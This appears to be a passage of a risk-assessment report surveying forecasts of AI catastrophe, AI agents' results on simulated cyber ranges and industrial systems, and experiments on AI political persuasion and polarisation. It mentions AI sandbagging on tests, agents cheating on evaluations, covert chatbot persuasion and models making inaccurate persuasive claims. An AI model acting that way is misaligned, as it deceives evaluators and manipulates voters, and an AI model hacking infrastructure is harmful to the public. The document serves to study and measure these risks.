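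This comparison with the Delphi study is more revealing because the financial threshold is the same. The forecasters' event requires far fewer deaths and can have any AI-related cause, so it should be more likely than a Delphi catastrophe from a single risk. Yet the Delphi panel gave 18% to power centralisation alone. Accumulated losses, harms that have no price and the use of means instead of medians explain some of the difference. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting sites, but 1.8% might lead a developer to a very different decision than 18%.

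Superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts for the smaller event, so they are not simply more optimistic. Their track record consists mostly of questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has yet shown that it extends to forecasts for 2050.

### Forecasts about infrastructure

Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. These errors deserve more attention, because the published risk models cover only attacks. Most respondents to a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology expected AI to make attacks faster and more numerous, mainly against poorly defended infrastructure, rather than to create new kinds of attack.

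Some forecasts of AI attacks on infrastructure can already be checked. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 forecasters gave a final estimate of 4% for such an attack on the infrastructure of G20 countries before July 2026. No qualifying attack occurred. On the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters gave a 1% chance of an infrastructure disaster before 2025 that cost over $1 billion and was widely attributed to an AI cyberattack (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). That didn't happen either.

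These results are weak evidence of skill. When the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 4% gets a Brier score of 0.0016 and a forecast of 1% gets 0.0001. Someone who always answered 0% would have scored perfectly on both questions but would be useless for warning of disasters. Telling good forecasters from complacent ones takes many questions, including some where the disaster does happen. The RAND initiative also required attribution to a state-linked group, so a criminal attack or a shared software failure would not have counted, however long the outage lasted.

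### Forecasts about jobs and democracy

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) collected predictions from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all factory work.

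Even then, they did not expect most people to stop working. Their median forecast for the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one fell from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. Their 80% range for 2050 was wide, from 45.5% to 61%. They attributed about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the economy to grow faster than it otherwise would. The same future could still count as a catastrophe under the Delphi study's financial threshold, which a loss of 10 million jobs would pass if each worker lost only $10,000.

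The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better tests of AI's abilities would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved. Some economists expected delays because businesses adopt technology slowly and power stations and data centres take years to build.

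In the rapid scenario, the median forecast was that the richest 10% of Americans would own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939. This forecast is only weak evidence of concentrated power, because the richest tenth is more than 30 million people.

The 2026 risk panel forecast how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Two currently are, China and Russia. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected little change by 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance of four or more, which would require at least two of today's eight large democracies to become authoritarian. Panellists who expected higher numbers pointed to better tools for surveillance and censorship.

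Attributing the whole 25% to AI would be wrong, because a democracy might collapse for other reasons, and a world with rapid AI progress might also have fiercer rivalry between states. The index is also too coarse to register a decline in a country's courts or elections that doesn't make the country authoritarian.

### What public surveys measure

Opinion polls usually ask how worried people are, whether they approve of AI or what they want the government to do. How worried someone is depends on how likely they think a harm is, how bad it would be and how well they could cope with it. Two clerks may both see a 10% chance of losing their jobs this year, but the one with no savings will be much more worried. The share of people who say they are worried about job loss is therefore not an estimate of how likely mass unemployment is.

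Experts do not always worry most about the harms they expect to be most severe. In the Delphi study, excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among their top concerns but twentieth in expected severity. The public can also be less pessimistic than experts when asked for a probability. In the 2026 risk panel, the public forecast a 35% chance of an AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, about half the superforecasters' figure.

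Surveys of the public can record only the risks that people notice. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans using 24 short scenarios, most of them about a fictional chatbot. In one, a user asks for African countries beginning with K, and the chatbot overlooks Kenya. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as those in how developers collect and use data.

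The design suits harms to individual users better than harms to a whole society. Li and colleagues left out AI's demand for resources because it rarely shows up in a single conversation. Concentrated power would be similarly hard to show, since a user may spot a wrong answer but can't tell from it how much of the country the same company advises.

Public surveys are much stronger evidence when the attitudes they measure are part of the harm. If voters stop accepting election results or come to despise the other side, a well-designed survey repeated over several years can measure the change directly, but it can't show whether AI caused it.

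Surveys can also show which risks and remedies people would accept. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of the economy, 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Economists may well know more about what a guarantee would cost, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much job insecurity other people should tolerate.

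## Tests of AI attacks on simulated infrastructure

The worked example of a grid attack depended most on the chance that an attacker reaches a utility's control system. Security researchers can measure something close to this chance by having an AI model attack a simulated network and counting how often it succeeds.

### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or AI agents can practise attacks. Evaluators give an agent a goal, such as finding a protected file, and leave it to work alone. The agent might find a badly configured server, pick up a password there and use it to enter the next machine. The evaluators record how far the agent gets, how often it reaches the goal, and how much time and computing power it uses.

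Ranges are harder than capture-the-flag challenges, which usually test one skill at a time by having the agent exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. An agent can be good at each skill and still lose track of what it is doing over the dozens of steps in a range.

Many of the public results come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before and after release. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, starting after the attacker has gained access. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, and evaluators group the steps into nine milestones to score partial progress.

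### Office networks and control systems

A water company uses its office network for email, billing and staff records, and its industrial control system to run the pumps and valves. *ICSrange* (2019), an early simulator, includes both, with a buffer zone between them. The industrial side has a supervisory system, through which staff watch and direct the plant, and programmable logic controllers, the small computers that operate the machinery. In a demonstration, an attack began in the office network and moved in stages to a set of simulated water tanks.

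An attacker who reaches only a water company's office network can still do serious harm by stealing customer records or locking the company out of its files. To cut off the water supply directly, the attacker usually has to get into the control system and understand its equipment. The need for that expertise has often discouraged hackers, as Alspach (2026) explains in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, but security experts now expect AI to supply much of it.

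### AISI's results in 2026

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None of them had completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

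The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network in which its designers had planted an attack route. AISI planted no route in Zero Energy, its hardest range, and added many standard defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range the first time AISI used it.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
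| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At $168 each, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

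With so few attempts, the success rates are imprecise. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 it runs from 26% to 88%. The apparent improvement of Mythos Preview between April and May could therefore be partly luck. For 12 successes in 12, the interval runs from 74% to 100%, so the December result is much more certain, at least under the conditions of the test.

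Those conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that make them refuse to help with hacking, and no security team watched the network or responded to alarms. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. They had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that they effectively started with a foothold in the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test separately how models perform when they start outside the network and when they start with a foothold.

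For a risk model, Zero Energy is therefore evidence of what happens after an intrusion begins. An assessor would still have to estimate how often attackers get a first foothold. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons and that the computers lacked recent security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but is also easier to search.

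Even so, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

### Tests on industrial systems

Zero Energy simulates the office and research network of a company doing sensitive commercial work and, despite its name, contains no power equipment. AISI's industrial range is Cooling Tower, which involves a seven-step attack on a control system.

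Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test gave little information about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower had no active defenders.

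The consultancy Booz Allen obtained a stronger result in its own isolated industrial laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. In one case, they got from a compromised outer system to the control network in just over 16 minutes. A plant's security staff could easily take longer than that to read an alert and decide whether it was genuine. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so independent replication would be especially useful.

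Testing on real equipment matters because a simulated controller may be simpler than the one it imitates. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies in another set of tests, which used devices found in water utilities and other industries. Disabling a water supply would still take more than planning an attack on one controller.

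### How tests can understate or overstate ability

AISI wants readers to treat the Zero Energy results as a lower bound on what the models can do. A model that fails may have run out of computing time. In the comparison of seven models, results improved by roughly the same amount each time AISI multiplied the computing budget by a given factor, with no sign of levelling off. AISI's early range tests stopped at 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words that a model processes), although the newest models were still improving at that point. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions.

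AISI uses a much lower limit, 2.5 million tokens, for a set of shorter hacking tasks, so that it can compare models over time. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task a leading model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Task length grows nearly sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with nearly threefold at the older one. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the set was too easy to measure its limits.

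A model's ability to carry out an attack also depends on its harness, or scaffold, the software that gives it tools, stores its notes and returns it to the task after an error. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos completed a break-in on a live network until a cheap harness let other models do the same. A developer that tests its model with a poor harness might conclude that the model is harmless, but a hobbyist could add a better harness after release.

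A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it recognised a test and expected a high score to delay its release, it could underperform and lead evaluators to underestimate its abilities. AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Safeguards also make test scores understate a model's abilities, because the model may refuse tasks it could complete. This is a good reason to test models without safeguards, even though ordinary users use them with safeguards on.

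Tests can also overstate a model's ability. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. For example, an agent might find the answer in a file that the evaluators forgot to remove, and score well without defeating any defence. In *The Offensive Frontier*, Booz Allen reduces one source of error by scoring models from network traffic and computer logs, so a model can't raise its score by falsely reporting success.

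Safeguards protect the public only if outsiders cannot remove them, and anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it. AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the gap may not hold for the recent jumps in ability.

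### Help for human attackers and defenders

A range measures what a model does alone, whereas most attackers would combine it with their own skills. A randomised trial is the clearest way to measure how much the model helps them. Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 computing students to two equal groups, give one group an AI assistant and ask everyone to break into the same simulated utility. If 10 students succeed without AI and 30 succeed with it, the assistant raised the success rate by an estimated 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 31. Random assignment should keep differences in skill between the groups small. The trial would supply the kind of "with AI" and "without AI" figures that the grid model needs.

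AISI did not measure help to human attackers in the Zero Energy test, but the result implies that someone who cannot hack could type in the goal and do about as well as the model did by itself. For an expert who could have broken in anyway, the test shows that the model might save time and money. It does not show how much more often the expert would succeed, or how much better the model would do with an expert directing it.

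Comparisons between models show how quickly the available help is growing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used challenges based on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for an AI. The zeros in the last row qualify the Zero Energy result, since a model can defeat a well-built simulated network every time and still fail the most difficult work on real products.

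Defenders can use the same skills. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that reached the top ten in a 48-hour industrial security competition with more than 1,000 teams. The relevant skills included analysing malicious software and tracing intrusions, which a utility needs after a break-in. When AISI tested its own live systems with several models, the models found critical flaws that its staff had missed and have since fixed. The models also raised many false alarms, particularly when they read source code, so experienced engineers had to check the findings.

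*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacker on a network of 13 machines, first with no defender, then with a second copy of the model defending, and then with a smaller model defending.

| Defender | Time until the attacker won | Machines fully controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| alias2-mini, a smaller model | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |

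The stronger defender roughly tripled the time and limited the damage, while the smaller one made little difference. Eight extra hours could be enough for a human team to arrive and disconnect the network. But these are single runs, and an earlier undefended session lasted five hours with only partial success, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders cannot use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A utility, for instance, cannot let an AI agent change the settings of a working substation without careful checks, whereas an attacker hardly cares if something breaks. Chismon's view is an expert's judgement, and the early evidence was mixed. Software makers issued security fixes at record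 rates over the summer, but attacks had not risen comparably by September. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

### From a solved range to a disabled sector

A real utility has several protections that the range lacked, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts don't give the chance that a serious attack reaches a real control system. If an assessor used that success rate for the utility in the earlier example and left the other "with AI" figures unchanged, the estimate would wrongly rise from one major outage every three years to six a year, and the estimated annual cost from $90 million to $1.5 billion.

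One is a security team, although its quality varies. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that US government testers simulating attacks gained extensive control of two critical infrastructure organisations' networks, and that only one security team detected and contained the first intrusion. Two organisations are too few to give a national rate, but they show that an assessor cannot assume an effective defence. Detection also limits retries, which matter because an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). Failed attempts had no consequences for the agent on AISI's early ranges, but at a real utility the first failure may lead staff to change every password.

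Equipment also varies between plants, because utilities buy controllers from different manufacturers, keep them for decades and connect them in their own ways. An attack that works at one plant may fail at the next. AI weakens this protection if it can learn unfamiliar equipment quickly, and Booz Allen's tests suggest it can. To cause a very large blackout, attackers would still need to succeed at many sites at about the same time, which GovAI identified as the main obstacle.

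Many plants also have safety systems separate from the main controls. If pressure in a boiler passes a fixed limit, a safety device can shut the boiler down whatever the control computer has ordered. This can prevent an explosion, but it also stops production, so an attacker who wants an outage may only need to trigger the shutdown. A test that ends when the agent takes over a controller cannot show whether the attack would cause an explosion or a shutdown.

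Staff may be able to keep a service running by opening valves and switching circuits by hand. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Other organisations may manage a reduced service. An attack that operators can repair in a day might therefore cause little harm, but if an attack destroys equipment, staff could be exhausted long before replacement equipment arrives.

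Finally, an attack requires someone who wants to cause an outage. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Criminals who want a ransom have little reason to black out a region and provoke a response from the army and intelligence services. A state at war, or a small group that wants disruption for its own sake, may already have the motive and lack only the skills.

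## Experiments on political persuasion and polarisation

Researchers also use randomised trials to study how AI might damage democratic institutions. These trials test whether AI can change people's minds. The results are relevant to harmful manipulation, one of the specified risks in the EU Code, and to polarisation and extremism.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers ask volunteers how strongly they agree with a statement, such as "Britain should build more nuclear power stations", on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each volunteer to chat with an AI that argues for the statement or with one that discusses something neutral, such as cooking. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuasion group ends at 55 and the cooking group at 51, the AI's effect is 4 points.

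Random assignment keeps other differences between the groups small, as it does in a trial of hacking assistants. Comparing results with the neutral-chat group accounts for the small changes people make simply because they answer the same question twice.

An average effect of 4 points could mean that everyone moved 4 points or that one person in ten moved 40. The second pattern would probably change more votes, because someone who goes from 30 to 70 has changed sides, while most people who move 4 points have not.

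### What makes a chatbot persuasive

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. On average, the chats lasted nine minutes and shifted participants' views by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that an AI using the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

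| Change | Points added to the effect |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Reward model that chooses replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The reward model is a second AI trained on past conversations to predict which replies change minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method made a small open model about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models therefore can't stop a determined campaign, because it could train its own small model.

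The small effect of personal information goes against a common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each person. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but many of those claims were wrong. Instructing a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive configurations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be a by-product of the method rather than the reason it works. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

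### Experiments during election campaigns

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that supported real candidates and one that argued for or against legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts.

| Vote | Participants | Shift on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | 2 to 3 points |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, 2024 | About 500 | More than 10 |
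| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | Up to 10 |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 2,118 | Up to 10 |

Americans' opinions of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump were probably harder to move because voters already knew both candidates well. Even so, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that a realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

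The Star's *Studies* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior member of both 2025 research teams, as saying that roughly one in ten Canadian and Polish respondents switched their vote. That figure seems to come from comparing people who talked with opposing chatbots. In Canada, the gap between these groups was 8 to 10 percentage points, but each chatbot raised voting intention for its own candidate by only 5 to 7 points from its level before the chat. When the researchers told the chatbot for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, to avoid facts and evidence, its effect fell from 7.2 points to 2.5.

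In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates. In the United States, the gap was 22.5 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. The AI fact-checker that assigned these scores agreed well with professional fact-checkers on news articles, but it sometimes gave a paragraph 0 out of 100 largely for being one-sided, including paragraphs that praised Harris. The scores therefore reflect one-sidedness as well as factual error, and the true gap in factual accuracy could be larger or smaller.

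More than a month later, Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again and estimated that about a third of the change remained. They compared each person's change just after the chat with the change that remained at the follow-up. For example, someone who had gone from 40 to 46 and then back to 42 had kept a third. When they compared the two groups at the follow-up, the difference was about a quarter of the original and too small to distinguish from chance. In their larger study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, so a third is a reasonable assumption for that period.

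It is unclear how suspicious the participants were of the AI. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they knew it would try to persuade them, but in Lin and colleagues' description of the American experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral. If participants believed this, the result may overstate how persuasive an openly partisan chatbot could be.

### Contests with human persuaders

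*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) described AI's political writing as roughly human-level, with its main potential lying in low cost and speed. Newer models perform well above that level in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader, some of whom competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

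| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

None of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the AI. Its advantage seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage may be much smaller in a telephone call, where the pace of speech limits how quickly it can deliver words.

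The people being persuaded were poor judges of accuracy. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner had made, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. An assessor therefore can't count on voters to notice when a persuasive AI is wrong.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. A conversation in January would therefore do little for a candidate in November unless the campaign repeated it.

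### From opinions to actions

Campaigns need people to vote, donate or volunteer, and a change of opinion is a poor predictor of whether they will. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

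The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were different from those that won the most signatures. Factual arguments were among the best methods for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. They still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the methods. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did.

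A developer that tests only for changes in opinion could therefore miss a model's ability to mobilise supporters. That ability may matter more in an election where most people have already chosen a side. However, signing a petition takes a minute, and these experiments don't show that a chatbot could get someone to spend an evening knocking on doors.

### Persuasion outside paid surveys

Most participants in these experiments were paid to take part, so the researchers had their attention, whereas a real campaign must first get people to talk to its chatbot. PsyPost, describing work by Zhongren Chen of Yale University and colleagues, reports that this difficulty substantially limits chatbots' effect on politics. The team's paper *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot was no more persuasive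 than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Conversation may therefore be more persuasive than written messages, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, but no more persuasive than what campaigns already show on television.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested whether a company with a popular assistant could use its users' attention to change their political views. The study recruited 3,160 people to use a purpose-built chatbot platform for eight weeks. Some participants used an ordinary chatbot, while others used one that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. At the end, some users of the ordinary chatbot had a single openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

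The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary. If it were 25 points on the 100-point scale, the shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The researchers had chosen basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change, so covert persuasion about abortion or immigration might achieve even less. They conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers.

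This is the most realistic test of covert persuasion so far. Its results are reassuring about any one user, but a tiny average effect can add up across a company's hundred million users.

Assistants can also affect elections without trying to persuade anyone, for example by giving a voter the wrong registration deadline, which can keep them from voting. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that chatbots have recommended candidates and given wrong information about voting.

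### From the laboratory to an election

An assessor can make a rough estimate of the effect on an election by multiplying three numbers:

shift in average opinion = immediate effect × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a chatbot immediately shifts opinion by 4 points among the voters it reaches, a campaign reaches 10% of voters with it, and a third of the effect lasts until election day. The average shift across all voters is then about 0.13 points (4 × 0.10 × ⅓). The table compares this scenario with three others. All four are invented.

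| Scenario | Immediate effect | Voters reached | Share that lasts | Shift in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot, a month before the vote | 4 points | 10% | One third | 0.13 points |
| The same chatbot, the day before | 4 points | 10% | All | 0.40 points |
| The same chatbot, ten months before | 4 points | 10% | 14% | 0.06 points |
| Popular assistant that argues covertly until election day | 0.4 points | 50% | All | 0.20 points |

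In the last row, the effect on each person is only a tenth of the size, as in the stealth experiment, but the assistant still moves the average more than the campaign's chatbot does a month before the vote. Reach matters as much as persuasiveness, and the owner of a popular assistant has far more reach than any campaign.

A shift on an opinion scale does not show how many votes would change. Suppose a campaign reaches 300,000 people in a state with 3 million voters, and 4% of them switch candidates. Of those 12,000 people, 4,000 still support the new candidate on election day. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the lead changes by 8,000 votes, or about 0.27 percentage points. Most elections have much wider margins, but Joe Biden won Arizona in 2020 by fewer than 11,000 votes.

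The calculation assumes that the campaign spreads its conversations evenly. A real campaign would concentrate them in the closest districts, where the shift could be several times larger. Choosing whom to contact could matter a great deal, even though tailoring the message to each person adds little. On the other hand, people who agree to discuss politics with a chatbot may already follow politics closely and have made up their minds.

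The calculation also leaves out turnout. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, each chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting among its own candidate's supporters by 2 to 3 points.

Opponents would respond as well. If two campaigns reach the same voters with equally good chatbots, their effects roughly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could then pass to the companies that supply the models, which decide what positions their models will argue for. A campaign might also attack its rival's chatbot instead of the chatbot's arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

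Finally, voters may resent attempts to persuade them with AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaign whose view differed from theirs. Respondents penalised campaigns for using AI and for trying to persuade. Some American campaigns were nevertheless experimenting with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). If voters came to suspect that every political message was from a machine, they might also stop listening to real volunteers. Experiments that measure opinions about a single policy would not detect this effect.

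### Social media feeds and polarisation

A chatbot can persuade people and still reduce polarisation, for example by moving everyone towards the centre. Researchers often measure affective polarisation, the hostility between political camps, with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other party or its voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the Polish experiment by Lin and colleagues, people who talked with a chatbot supporting Karol Nawrocki rated his voters about 4.5 points more warmly than people who talked with one supporting his rival. This comparison can't show whether the first chatbot made people feel warmer towards Nawrocki's voters or the second made them feel colder.

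Much research on polarisation concerns the algorithms that rank posts in social media feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 consenting X users for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. The researchers' software moved these posts up the feed for some users and down for others.

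In the final paper, which *Science* published in 2025, the change in the feed shifted feelings towards the other party by about 2 points, which the researchers compared to about three years of ordinary change in the United States. Users who saw fewer hostile posts became warmer, and those who saw more became colder. Hostile posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away. The experiment lasted ten days, so it can't show whether feelings would keep changing over a year or level off.

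Earlier experiments had found smaller effects. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no measurable effect on polarisation. But a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may offset each other, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of hostile posts.

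An experiment on X that Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 suggests another explanation. Users who switched from a chronological feed to X's algorithm for seven weeks in 2023 moved towards more conservative opinions on several issues, but switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they still saw those activists' posts after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as the 2020 studies did, can therefore miss influence that has already happened. Neither switch measurably changed affective polarisation.

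All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same, so they can't show how politicians and publishers adapt to an algorithm. If the algorithm spreads insults furthest, candidates learn to insult their opponents, and voters with a chronological feed hear the insults too.

AI can also make political arguments less hostile. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy, so measuring only changes in opinion would have missed these benefits.

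### Conspiracy beliefs and extremist material

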